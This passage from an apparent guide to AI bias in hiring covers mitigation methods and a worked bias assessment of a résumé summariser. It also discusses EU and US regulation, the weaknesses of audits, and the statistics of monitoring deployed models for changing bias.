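Deployers can edit a model this way only if they have access to its internals, which rules out most commercial models. The edit also covers only the groups for which someone has found a direction in those internals. Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*, tested 29 models. Those with post-training selected women 13% more often than otherwise identical men and Black candidates 8% more often than White ones, but disabled candidates 6% less often than non-disabled ones. An edit for race and gender alone would probably leave the disability penalty in place.

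### Removing names and other group signals

A deployer can delete a name instead of telling the model to ignore it. In Hoffstedde and colleagues' test, this removed nearly all of the gender gap, as it was bound to, because the paired résumés differed only in their names. More surprisingly, GPT-4o refused 42% of requests in which a privacy filter had replaced the name with a placeholder.

Real résumés contain other clues to gender. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) gave models matched résumés that differed in names, titles, pronouns and descriptive wording. The models estimated salaries 1% to 3% higher for the male versions. Where names, titles and pronouns had a detectable effect, they explained between a third and three fifths of the gap. The rest came from the wording, such as "technical lead" for men and "people manager" for women. The researchers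 deliberately chose stereotyped wording, so the split may differ on real résumés.

Gender can be harder to hide in some languages. German grammar often marks it, as in "Ingenieur" and "Ingenieurin" for a male and a female engineer. *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026) reports that gender could still be recovered from German résumés written by language models, even after the researchers had anonymised them and made the wording gender-neutral.

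A model that can infer a person's background may not act on it, and the evidence on hiring outcomes conflicts. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (Tan, Khoo et al., 2026) gave 18 models résumés from Singapore that omitted names but included languages, hobbies and volunteering. The models generally ranked Chinese and Caucasian men highest and Malay and Indian women near the bottom. *Beyond the Name* (Chen and Xiao, 2026) kept the stated language identical and varied only the description of activities and interests. The models still identified the intended background 75.7% of the time, but any common difference between minority and Anglo candidates' scores was below 0.13 points out of 100.

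The studies may disagree partly because they measured bias differently. One of Tan and colleagues' tests counted how often a résumé got the top score, so a one-point difference could keep a candidate off the shortlist. Chen and Xiao found that forcing models to choose between two equally qualified candidates also created apparent bias. The impact ratio was 0.39, but the apparent bias disappeared when the models could declare a tie.

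Languages listed on résumés may explain some of the remaining bias. Tan and colleagues tested four models on résumés that differed only in a stated language, and all four selected the Chinese-associated version most often. Deployers therefore have good reason to remove languages that a job doesn't require. But removing every clue to an applicant's demographic group would also remove useful evidence, such as relevant volunteer work.

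### Light fine-tuning

Deployers who can fine-tune a model often use LoRA, which leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small number of additional ones. This costs much less than pretraining.

The reduction in bias can be small. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) compares LoRA fine-tuning with activation steering, which shifts a model's internal activations without training. Across six models, LoRA reduced one measure of dialect bias by 3% to 10%, and steering reduced it by 7% to 21%. Even after steering, the models chose a Standard American English continuation for African American English text between a third and half of the time.

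Steering can also damage the text. *LoRA for Gender-Inclusive Rewriting and Activation Steering for Counter-Narrative Generation* (2026) describes a small Gemma model that turned "Boys are careless" into "People of all gender identities lack awareness and responsibility." The new sentence no longer singles out boys, but it insults everyone. Fine-tuning can overcorrect too, as it did with Görge and colleagues' gender-swapped text.

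### Keeping the model out of a decision

A deployer can let a model extract dates and qualifications from résumés but leave the choice of candidates to people. Google imposed a broader restriction when it suspended Gemini's generation of images of people, which also blocked harmless requests.

Bias can still reach the decision if recruiters rely on text the model wrote. In Keita and colleagues' study, the models described the female versions of the résumés with more words about warmth and fewer about agency, largely because they repeated the résumés' own wording. Reading the model's reasons is a weak safeguard, since Karvonen and Marks found that the reasons given for biased decisions didn't mention race or gender.

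People may also be more biased than the model. In past experiments summarized by Wang, Shen and Thaler, employers gave equally qualified Black candidates 32% fewer positive responses than White ones, and disabled candidates 41% fewer than non-disabled ones. A deployer should therefore test the human process too before assuming it is fairer.

### Comparison with changing the data

| Measure | Reach | Cost | Durability | Main side effect |
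|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Any model that accepts them | Almost none | May fail when the prompt or model changes | Over-adjustment |
| Prompt rewriting | Requests that pass through the deployer's software | Low | Needs retesting with each model | Errors where context settles the answer |
| Removing group signals | Clues the software can find | Low | Largely independent of the model | Refusals and lost information |
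| Choosing among outputs | Tasks with several possible outputs | Rises as the wanted group becomes rarer | Works while labels stay accurate | Delay and labelling errors |
| Light fine-tuning | Behaviour covered by the examples | Moderate | Ends when the deployer changes models | Unplanned changes in other answers |
| Internal editing | Chosen attributes in models with open internals | Low, but needs expertise | Needs new directions for each model | Some loss of ability |
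| Keeping the model out | The tasks the deployer withholds | Staff time | Lasts as long as staff follow the rule | Human bias |
| Changing the training data | Everyone who uses the model | High, especially for pretraining | Remains in the model, though later training can weaken it | Depends on the method, such as repeated or lost examples |

A deployer's correction may not work on a later version of a model, because the underlying bias can reverse. In Gao and colleagues' tests, GPT-3.5-turbo favoured White-sounding names by 2.1 percentage points, while GPT-4o-mini favoured Black-sounding names by 0.6. Raising Black candidates' scores to offset the older model's bias would have increased the bias in the newer one.

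Changing the data has a wider effect, but developers need to change it at the right stage. Wang, Shen and Thaler compared ten models before and after post-training and found that the advantages for women and Black candidates grew about fivefold, while the penalty for disabled candidates more than doubled. In the one model family with fully open data, the safety examples used in post-training mentioned disability less often than race or gender, and were much less likely to argue for disabled people's equality. Balancing only the pretraining data would leave this later source of bias in place.

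## Running a structured bias assessment

A structured bias assessment is a series of decisions about one use of a model, each with a written output. The order matters because an organisation that chooses its metric or pass mark after seeing the results can often find one that lets the model pass.

Suppose an employer wants a language model to write a 100-word summary of each job application. Recruiters will use the summaries to decide whom to interview. The model doesn't select anyone, but recruiters may never learn about a qualification it leaves out.

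| Step | Output for the application summariser |
|---|---|
| 1. Define the use and possible harms | A page naming the jobs, the readers of the summaries, and the ways a bad summary could cost someone an interview |
| 2. Choose groups and metrics | A list of groups, with the gap in omitted qualifications as the main metric and the impact ratio for each job as a check |
| 3. Set thresholds and name who can halt release | A largest acceptable gap of two percentage points, and a signed statement of who decides |
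| 4. Gather data | 1,000 past applications, each in two versions |
| 5. Test | Gaps with confidence intervals |
| 6. Investigate causes | The component responsible for any gap |
| 7. Decide | Release, restrict, change or abandon |
| 8. Document | A file of every earlier output, including failed tests |

### Setting the terms before the test

The summariser could cause all three kinds of harm described at the start. It could leave out a nurse's licence so that she misses an interview, describe women as "supportive" when it would describe men as having "led", or garble applications written in a second language. The Federation of American Scientists' *A Policy Agenda for Fostering Trust and Fairness in AI* (2026) also lists systems that serve an illegitimate purpose even when they work as intended, which raises the question of whether to use the tool at all. If only 40 people apply, for example,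 recruiters can read the applications themselves.

The assessment should cover groups protected by law and any others for which there is already evidence of possible bias. The hiring tests described earlier found penalties for older and disabled candidates, so testing only for race and sex bias would miss known problems.

No formula gives the largest acceptable gap. If 10,000 women apply each year, a gap of two percentage points means that about 200 more of them lose a qualification from their summaries than would if they had men's names. The employer has to decide whether it could defend that number to the applicants.

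The threshold should apply to the confidence interval as well as the estimate. If the employer required only that the difference not be statistically significant, a model tested on very few applications would nearly always pass. A stricter rule requires the whole 95% interval to lie within two points of zero. Suppose the two versions of an application get different results 5% of the time. With 200 applications, the interval extends about 3.1 points either side of the estimate, so the model would fail even if the measured gap were zero. With 1,000 applications, it extends about 1.4 points, and a fair model can pass.

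The employer should also decide at this stage who can halt the release. That person's performance targets shouldn't depend on the release, which usually rules out the manager who bought the tool.

### Testing the whole system

Neumann and Singh argue in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* that auditing a model on its own misses what happens when it interacts with other components. In their example, an employee tells a workplace support chatbot, "I'm feeling overwhelmed". A database adds recent messages about deadlines, another service classifies the case as a crisis, and the system files a formal report, even though each component may have worked as intended.

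Besides the model, the summariser includes the employer's instructions, software that extracts text from the uploaded file, and perhaps a privacy filter. If the extraction software scrambles two-column résumés, testing the model on clean, pasted text won't reveal the problem. The employer should therefore test the complete system to find harms, then test the components to find the causes of those harms.

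For the main test, the employer takes 1,000 past applications, gives each a man's name and a woman's name, and checks whether the summary mentions the most important qualification. Suppose these are the results:

| Result | Applications |
|---|---|
| Both summaries include the qualification | 890 |
| Neither summary includes it | 40 |
| Only the woman's summary omits it | 48 |
| Only the man's summary omits it | 22 |

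The gap is (48 − 22) / 1,000, or 2.6 percentage points. If b and c are the two counts of applications with differing results and n is the total, then:

standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n

This gives 0.83 points, and a 95% interval from about 1.0 to 4.2. The summariser fails.

To find the cause, the employer reruns the test, changing one component at a time. Suppose the gap remains with different extraction software but disappears when the instruction "summarise the candidate's strengths" is replaced with a fixed list of qualifications to report. The employer should confirm the fix on 1,000 applications it hasn't used before, because the fix may work only on the examples that led to it. If only the woman's summary omits the qualification in 14 pairs, and only the man's in 11, the gap is 0.3 points, with an interval from −0.7 to 1.3, and the summariser passes.

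The employer would repeat the test for other groups, for example by changing graduation dates to signal age. It could then release the tool with a restriction, such as requiring recruiters to open the full application before rejecting anyone. The file should include the first, failed test, because a reader who saw only the second wouldn't know that the result depends on how an instruction is worded. The result applies only to the version tested.

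### What the main frameworks leave open

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has a voluntary framework that organises risk work under the headings govern, map, measure and manage. Its 2024 profile for generative AI, AI 600-1, lists harmful bias among 12 risks and suggests actions for each. These include field tests with different groups, paired prompts, and metrics such as demographic parity and equalised odds where a model's output feeds into a decision. The profile doesn't specify which metric should take priority when they conflict, or how large a gap is acceptable.

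The technical report ISO/IEC TR 24027 (2021) describes sources of bias and ways to measure it. ISO/IEC TS 12791 (2024) describes how to treat unwanted bias in classification and regression, so it is better suited to a tool that scores applicants than to one that writes about them. Neither document sets a pass mark that applies to every use.

Datasheets and model cards are formats for disclosure. A datasheet, proposed by Timnit Gebru and colleagues, describes a dataset's purpose, contents, collection and suitable uses, including which groups it identifies. A model card, proposed by Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, describes a model's intended uses and reports its performance by group. The employer could use a vendor's card to learn whether anyone had tested the model on job applications. A model can still be badly biased even if its card is complete and accurate.

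Raman and colleagues also avoid setting a fixed threshold for general-purpose models, such as requiring each group's selection rate to be at least 80% of the highest group's, because the developer doesn't know the context in which the model will be used. This is a good reason not to impose one threshold on all developers, but the employer still needs to set one because it knows what the summaries are for.

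### The EU AI Act

The AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes systems that analyse and filter job applications or evaluate candidates. The Act can exempt preparatory work, which a vendor might argue includes summaries, but the exemption doesn't cover systems that profile people.

Article 10 requires providers of high-risk systems to use data that is relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. They must also examine the data for biases likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights, or lead to unlawful discrimination, and take appropriate measures against those biases. The article does not specify a fairness metric or numerical limit.

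These duties don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national supervision were behind schedule. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for employment and other stand-alone uses on the high-risk list, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices.

Systems already on the market by those dates fall under the rules only if their design later changes significantly. A vendor could therefore release a summariser in November 2027 and leave it largely unchanged without taking on the Article 10 duties. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes. Europe's existing discrimination laws apply to employers throughout.

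### New York City's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144 bars employers from using an automated employment decision tool unless it has had a bias audit within the past year, according to the *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* page of the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. Employers must also publish information about the audit and notify candidates. Enforcement began in July 2023.

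Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, explain the calculation. For a tool that selects people, the auditor reports selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race and for combinations of the two. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median. The law doesn't require any minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool without breaking this particular law. The audit needn't cover age or disability, and it can leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data.

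Employers also have considerable freedom to decide whether the law applies to them. It applies only if the tool's output is the sole factor in the decision, the most important one, or one that overrides other conclusions, according to Consumer Reports' *New Research*. An employer could say that its recruiters, not the summaries, determine who gets an interview. The law also applies to tools that produce a score, classification or recommendation, so a plain summary may fall outside it.

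Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours looking for published audits and found 116, from about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. More than half of the audits included at least one impact ratio below 0.8. About 16% of the audit reports used test data instead of records of actual applicants, and in some cases a random number generator produced the scores, so those audits could not show how the tool treats people.

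Enforcement of New York City's Local Law 144 has been weak. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the New York State Comptroller examined enforcement in December 2025 and called it "ineffective". The company blog post *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026* gives figures from that review. The city had found one problem at 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies. The city had received only two complaints in two years, but this is weak evidence of compliance because rejected applicants rarely know what software an employer used. The city agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including more proactive reviews.

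### Tools that pass overall but fail for particular jobs

The law also lets auditors pool data from different jobs and employers. Dunham (2026), in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, quotes the researcher Sarah Bana on a tool that favours one group for warehouse jobs and disfavours it for finance jobs. Suppose 100 Black and 100 White people apply for each kind of job:

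| | Black applicants selected | White applicants selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 60 | 40 | 0.67 for White applicants |
| Finance | 30 | 50 | 0.60 for Black applicants |
| Both | 90 | 90 | 1.00 |

The pooled audit shows perfect parity, though neither job reaches 0.8.

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford-led study, found hidden disparities in practice. It used records from the vendor pymetrics covering 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Applicants played online games that measured traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. A model for each position then recommended or rejected them.

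Across all positions, the models recommended 58.3% of White applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The impact ratio for Black applicants was 0.90, which passes the 0.8 rule of thumb. An earlier study by pymetrics researchers also found no overall differences large enough to prompt scrutiny.

The researchers then examined each position separately, counting it as having adverse impact if a group's ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant after correcting for the number of positions tested. By this standard, 10.6% of positions had adverse impact against Black applicants and 5.3% against Asian applicants. Those positions received 25.9% of all applications from Black people and 14.7% of those from Asian people. If both groups had been recommended at the rate of the most selected group, another 11,513 applications from Black people and 29,320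 from Asian people would have received a recommendation.

| Occupation group | Positions with enough data | Overall impact ratio, Black applicants | Positions with adverse impact against them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing and mathematics | 48 | 0.81 | 16.7% |
| Management | 34 | 0.87 | 14.7% |
| Business and finance | 115 | 0.83 | 13.9% |
| Office support | 41 | 0.83 | 7.3% |
| Sales | 64 | 0.94 | 3.1% |
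| Architecture and engineering | 8 | 0.65 | 25.0% |

Even grouping positions by occupation hid most of the problem. Only architecture and engineering, which had just eight positions with enough data, had an overall ratio below 0.8.

The disparities appeared even though the games contain no obvious demographic information and pymetrics tries to remove bias from each model before use. One possible reason is that the applicants for a job differed from the people in the data used to check the model.

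This is strong evidence that pooled ratios can hide disparities at a real vendor. It doesn't show how common such disparities are among tools that read résumés or use language models. Adverse impact isn't automatically illegal, since an employer may be able to show that the test relates to the job. The researchers couldn't judge whether it did because they had no measure of applicants' ability.

They also found that 4% of people who applied to ten positions were not recommended for any of them, which is more than would be expected if the models' decisions were independent. When many employers use the same vendor, a person rejected by one model is more likely to be rejected elsewhere, and an audit of one employer can't detect this harm.

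For the summariser, the employer should therefore calculate interview rates separately for each job. Some jobs will have too few applicants for a reliable ratio. Paired tests are more useful for those jobs because the employer can create as many pairs as it needs.

### State and federal law in the United States

Colorado's 2024 AI Act, which was due to be in force by now, imposed a duty of reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. A federal court blocked its enforcement in April 2026, according to *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026). In May, the state replaced it with a much narrower law, SB 26-189. *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) gives the new law's starting date as 1 January 2027, unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it.

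Colorado's new law covers automated tools that materially influence important decisions, such as those about employment. It drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination (DLA Piper, *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation*, 2026) and the requirement for annual impact assessments, but keeps duties to disclose information and maintain records, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation (ArentFox Schiff, *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*). A company can't use a contract to shift the cost of its own discriminatory use of a tool to someone else (Holland & Knight, 2026), so an employer can't rely on its vendor to pay for such claims.

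Illinois's amended Human Rights Act, in force since January 2026, bans discriminatory uses of AI in employment and requires employers to give notice when they use it, according to Cunningham and Witt (2026).

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act has long let people challenge a practice that disproportionately excludes a group, even if nobody intended it to, under a rule called disparate impact. Executive Order 14281, which President Trump signed in April 2025, directed agencies to give such cases lower priority. Bommasani and colleagues considered the order's effect on future employment policy unclear. But an executive order can't repeal a statute, and applicants can still sue.

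In *Mobley v. Workday*, a Black job seeker claims that Workday's software screened him out of more than 100 positions because of his race, age and disability. Dunham reports the judge's ruling that Workday can be treated as an employer because it does screening its clients would otherwise do. Bana warns that employers still face legal risk too.

Federal policy also uses the word "unbiased" in a different sense. A July 2025 order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", directed agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. It criticised image generators for changing the race or sex of historical figures. Neither principle measures how a model treats job applicants, so a model could satisfy both and still write worse summaries for women.

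### The legal risk of adjusting results

An employer that finds a disparity can't correct it by adding points to one group's scores, because the Civil Rights Act of 1991 prohibits adjusting scores on employment tests, or using different cut-offs, on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against New Haven, Connecticut, for discarding the results of a firefighters' promotion exam after few minority candidates scored high enough. Fear of a lawsuit didn't justify the decision without a strong basis in evidence that the city would have been liable for disparate impact if it had used the results.

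The Court also said that an employer may consider, before giving a test, how to design it to be fair to everyone, so the timing of a correction matters. Replacing the summariser's instructions for all applicants before release probably carries much less risk than reserving interviews for women after the results are in. The risk of re-weighting training data by race or sex is harder to judge, because re-weighting happens during design but uses group membership directly.

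### Finding out who belongs to which group

An impact ratio requires knowing applicants' race or sex, and many don't disclose it. About 60% of applicants in the pymetrics data gave no race. Gerchick and colleagues found that 83% of New York audits lacked race or sex for some applicants, and they calculated how much this could matter. If a group has a known applicants, s of whom were selected, and x applicants have no label, the group's selection rate must lie between two limits:

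s / (a + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (s + x) / (a + x)

Suppose a tool selected 80 of 200 women and 50% of men, and another 100 applicants didn't state their sex. The reported impact ratio is 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.80. If all 100 were women, the ratio would be 0.53 if the tool rejected them all and 1.20 if it selected them all. By this calculation, 70% of the ratios in the New York audits that gave enough information could have been below 0.8. The researchers acknowledge that this assumption is extreme. When they instead assumed that the missing applicants were split among groups in the same proportions as the others, the figure was 28%.

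Collecting more labels creates its own risks, since a file of applicants' ethnicity and health could leak or help someone discriminate. European data protection law therefore restricts the use of "special categories" of data, which include race, religion, health and sexual orientation but not sex or age. The 2026 amendment to the AI Act allows an exception for detecting and correcting bias, under these conditions:

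- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, can't do the job effectively.
- The organisation limits reuse of the data and protects it with strong security and privacy measures, such as replacing names with codes.
- Only authorised people can see the data, and the organisation documents their access.
- No other party receives the data or has access to it.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
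- Its records explain why it needed the data.

The earlier version of this permission covered only providers of high-risk systems. The European Union extended it to deployers and to other AI systems and models, but only where bias could harm health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. It is already in force, although the high-risk duties it supports don't start until December 2027. The permission doesn't oblige deployers to look for bias.

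The employer would struggle to meet the first condition for the summariser's main test, because paired tests with invented names don't need anyone's sensitive data. It has a better case for studying real applicants' interview rates, which tests with invented names can't measure. The ban on sharing the data may also make an independent audit difficult. The auditor could write the analysis and have the employer's authorised staff run it, but would then have to trust that they ran it correctly.

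### Who audits, and what they leave out

An auditor who depends on a client for data, payment and future work has reasons to be lenient. Gerchick and colleagues describe one auditor that said tools had "passed" even when most applicants' demographic data was missing. They found no published audit in which that auditor failed a tool on any point.

Developers that audit themselves also choose what to examine. *Teaching Parrots to See Red* (Shieh and Monroe-White, 2025) reviewed ten self-audits by OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, which contained 23 bias evaluations. Seventeen of these evaluations assumed a malicious user, were designed to provoke a biased answer or began with explicitly harmful material. But ordinary requests can also cause harm. When asked for a story about a star student who helps a struggling one, a model wrote about John helping Maria, who had recently moved from Mexico.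 The self-audits covered older models, but most of the employer's test cases should still be real applications, not attempts to trick the model.

An independent audit can test realistic cases and still fail to examine the system's purpose. Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, illustrate this with software that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. The software predicted future costs instead of medical need. Because the health system had spent less on Black patients than on White patients with comparable illnesses, Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score. A measure closer to need would have raised the Black share of selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. An audit that checked only how accurately the software predicted costs could have approved it.

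Ragnedda and Ruiu want audits to establish who defined the problem, who controls the system, who benefits from it, who is harmed by its errors, and who can contest its decisions. They also want affected communities to have a say in the objective before the system is released.

Existing frameworks already provide for some of this. Ragnedda and Ruiu acknowledge that NIST's framework includes a decision on whether to use a system at all, and that the AI Act requires some deployers to assess effects on fundamental rights. But parts of these frameworks are voluntary, and it is often unclear who has the authority to challenge a system's purpose.

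Another reply is that measurement exposed the health software's flaw in the first place. Researchers compared its scores with both patients' costs and how ill they were. An audit can test an objective this way if the auditor has data on a different outcome. It can't settle disputes about values, such as whether to give extra care to the sickest patients or to those it would help most. An auditor has no obvious authority to make that choice for a hospital, but can record who made it and which alternatives they rejected.

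The same issue arises in hiring. For each position, pymetrics trained its model to distinguish at least 50 current employees from random people in its database. If such a model recommended every group at the same rate, its impact ratio would be 1 even if resembling the current staff were a poor reason to interview someone.

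## Monitoring a deployed model for bias

An application summariser that passes its release test can become biased later, even if the employer doesn't change the software. The test covered only one version of the system, one set of applications and one set of instructions. A recruitment drive abroad may bring in more applications written in a second language. Recruiters may ask for shorter summaries, which leave less room for qualifications. A manager may add a description of the company's culture to the instructions. Adding similar details widened racial gaps in Karvonen and Marks's hiring tests.

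The model itself can also change, because many deployers use one that a provider runs. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) found that DeepSeek used the name "deepseek-chat" for ten successive releases over 19 months. A provider can also change its filters, hidden instructions or request routing without changing the model's name.

### How one model's bias changed in a year

Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, asked language models from five providers whether to invest in a startup, and how much. The main comparisons used one pitch and varied the founder's name and university. The 216 founder profiles covered two genders, six origins, three names for each combination of gender and origin, two levels of university prestige and three countries. Each model judged every profile 25 times per run. Facchini ran the test in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026, making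 248,400 calls in total.

Founders from elite universities such as Harvard received more money in all 16 runs with the main pitch, as did female founders. An elite education isn't a protected attribute, and investors may have good reasons to value it. Facchini chose this attribute because its effect was large enough to track over time.

Only one of the four models tested in 2025, OpenAI's gpt-4.1-2025-04-14, was still available under the same name a year later. The table shows four of the nine effects that Facchini measured, in standard deviations of the amount invested.

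| Effect on investment | September 2025 | September 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite university | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Female founder | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| French name, compared with White American | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Chinese university, compared with US | −0.24 | −0.10 | −0.03 |

Taken together, the nine effects changed significantly over the year (p = 0.005). This is fairly good evidence that the overall pattern changed, though Facchini settled on the hypothesis only after collecting the data. No single change remained significant after Facchini allowed for the number of comparisons and the small number of names (six for the French result, for example). The cause of the overall change is unknown, but it can't be the wording of the prompts, which was identical in both years.

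The models that replaced the 2025 ones also favoured elite founders, but to different degrees and sometimes in a different way. DeepSeek-V3.1 funded elite founders 7 percentage points more often than other founders and, when it funded them, gave them about €30,400 more. A year later, its successor funded elite founders 33 points more often than others but gave them only about €9,400 more. An auditor who checked only the amounts would have concluded that the bias had shrunk.

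Bias may also change within weeks. The elite-university effect in Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 rose from 0.71 to 0.88 between September and October 2026. Facchini repeated each model's test only once, so the rise could be ordinary variation between runs.

### Twelve generations of open models

Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Moving Target*, tested three successive generations of four open model families. They ran five tests of truthfulness, fairness and safety, each with three prompt formats, for 180 evaluations. Scores changed by an average of 8.0 percentage points from one generation to the next, compared with about 2.2 points expected from chance, and 47.5% of the changes were declines.

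The table shows accuracy on a version of BBQ, the multiple-choice test of stereotypes.

| Model family | First generation | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yi | 40.8% | 56.3% | 63.5% |
| Qwen | 40.7% | 65.0% | 43.0% |
| Mistral | 49.7% | 56.2% | 61.3% |
| Gemma | 31.7% | 30.3% | 65.0% |

BBQ scores changed by an average of 14.6 points per generation, compared with 4.5 points on a version of CrowS-Pairs, the other fairness test. Some of the BBQ changes probably reflect ability more than bias. Guessing among BBQ's three answers would score about 33%, so the first two Gemma models may have been unable to do the task.

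All 12 models had at most 12 billion parameters, and four of the five tests differed from their standard versions, so the 8-point average may not apply to large commercial models. Still, Qwen's drop from 65.0% to 43.0% is a good reason not to assume that a new model is as fair as its predecessor.

### Finding out which version answered

A deployer can't tell what a test result applies to without knowing which version of the model produced it. *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served* reviews the public documentation of seven developers and six hosting companies. None of these 13 providers met the paper's full standard, which requires a provider to identify the version it evaluated, show which version answers each request, and explain when a change leads to new tests.

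In a separate review of nine developers and seven hosts, Abraham and Bucknall found that all nine developers offered versioned model names, but only two published a list showing which version each general name currently refers to. None let an outsider confirm that a response came from the model described in its safety evaluation.

The same OpenAI model can also behave differently depending on the host, because Microsoft's Azure service applies a content filter by default that OpenAI's own service does not. It is technically possible for hosts to keep better records of model versions. Replicate, for example, identifies each version by a code calculated from its contents and keeps older versions available.

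### Designing the monitoring system

A monitoring system needs several sources of evidence because each misses some problems. The employer with the application summariser could use these:

| Source | What the employer does | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed paired tests | Reruns the same 1,000 pairs of applications every month and after any known change | Problems with new kinds of application |
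| Live traffic | Checks a random sample of real summaries and compares interview rates by group | Small gaps, and groups it can't identify |
| Complaints | Gives applicants and recruiters a way to report errors | Bias that no individual can see |
| Version log | Records the requested model, the model named in the response, the host, the instructions and the settings | Changes the provider doesn't disclose |

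The employer should keep one set of tests fixed so that a different result points to a change in the system. It also needs a second set drawn from recent applications, because the fixed set will gradually become less typical. It should rerun the tests immediately if the version number changes or the provider gives notice that it will retire the model. Facchini found that some changes appear only on the provider's website. In October 2026, for example, Google announced in its changelog that it was answering requests for gemini-3.7-flash with gemini-3.8-flash.

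Complaints help find individual errors but are poor at revealing small differences between groups. Eloundou and colleagues point out that subtle biases linked to users' names, even if no single user could detect them, could reinforce stereotypes across ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users.

The two-point limit from the release test can also serve as the alert threshold. If the gap exceeds it, staff could repeat the test on new applications within a week. If the second test confirms the gap, the person with authority to halt the release could suspend the tool or roll it back to an earlier version.

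A rollback works only while the provider still offers the earlier version. Within a year, providers had retired two of Facchini's four original models and withdrawn a third from the service used to test it. Stated notice periods ranged from none to six months, and in the two cases Facchini could check, the provider gave three months instead of the promised six. The employer therefore needs a fallback that doesn't depend on the model, such as having recruiters read the full applications.

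A vendor that monitors its own tool may have an incentive to hide problems. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *A Benchmark for Strategic Auditee Gaming Under Continuous Compliance Monitoring*, simulated a company that knew which reports an auditor would check. The company reported honestly in the audited rounds and misreported its results by five points in the others, so the audits never caught it. Small samples also make misreporting easier to hide, since the margin of error near a 50% rate is about three points with 1,000 cases but ten points with 100. Unannounced checks at random times make it harder for a company to be honest only when audited, and a minimum sample size limits the margin of error.

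### How many cases a test needs

The number of cases depends mainly on the size of the gap that the employer wants to detect. If p₁ and p₂ are the two groups' rates, the number needed in each group is roughly:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The figure 7.85 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real gap of that size (its power) and a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no gap. When the rates are near 50%, the part in square brackets is about 0.5. Detecting a 5-point gap takes about 7.85 × 0.5 / 0.05² = 1,570 cases per group. A 1-point gap takes about 39,200, because a gap one fifth as large needs 25 times as many cases.

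An employer with 200 male and 200 female applicants a month would need almost eight months to detect the 5-point gap and more than 16 years to detect the 1-point gap, by which time the model would have changed many times.

Paired tests need fewer cases because each application serves as its own comparison:

number of pairs = 7.85 × share of pairs with different results / gap²

If the two versions of an application get different results 5% of the time, detecting a two-percentage-point gap takes about 980 pairs. Detecting the same gap by comparing real applications from men and women would take about 2,700 from each group, if the summariser left out a key qualification in about 7.5% of them.

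### Repeated tests and false alarms

A monitoring system that compares many groups and jobs will raise some alarms by chance. With 20 independent comparisons at the 5% level and no real gaps, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

The simplest correction, called Bonferroni, divides the 5% by the number of comparisons. Each of the 20 comparisons must then be significant at the 0.25% level, which keeps the overall chance of a false alarm below 5%. Because this makes each test less sensitive, detecting a 5-point gap near a 50% rate with 80% power would take about 2,990 cases per group instead of 1,570.

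The Holm correction, which Facchini used, gives the same protection but misses fewer real gaps. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 5%/20, the next with 5%/19, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold.

Repeating one comparison over time causes the same problem. A team that runs a separate test on new data every week, at the 5% level, has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Adding new data to the old and testing again also raises the false alarm rate, because each test gives the team another chance to find a gap.

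Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, developed a test that stays valid however often someone checks it. It works like a series of bets that the model favours one group. The score starts at 1, and for each pair of decisions the software multiplies it by:

1 + λ × (decision for the man − decision for the woman)

A selection counts as 1 and a rejection as 0. The stake, λ, must be set before the software receives the decisions. If the model favours neither group, the wins and losses balance on average, and the chance that the score ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The team can therefore check the score after every decision and raise an alarm as soon as it reaches 20.

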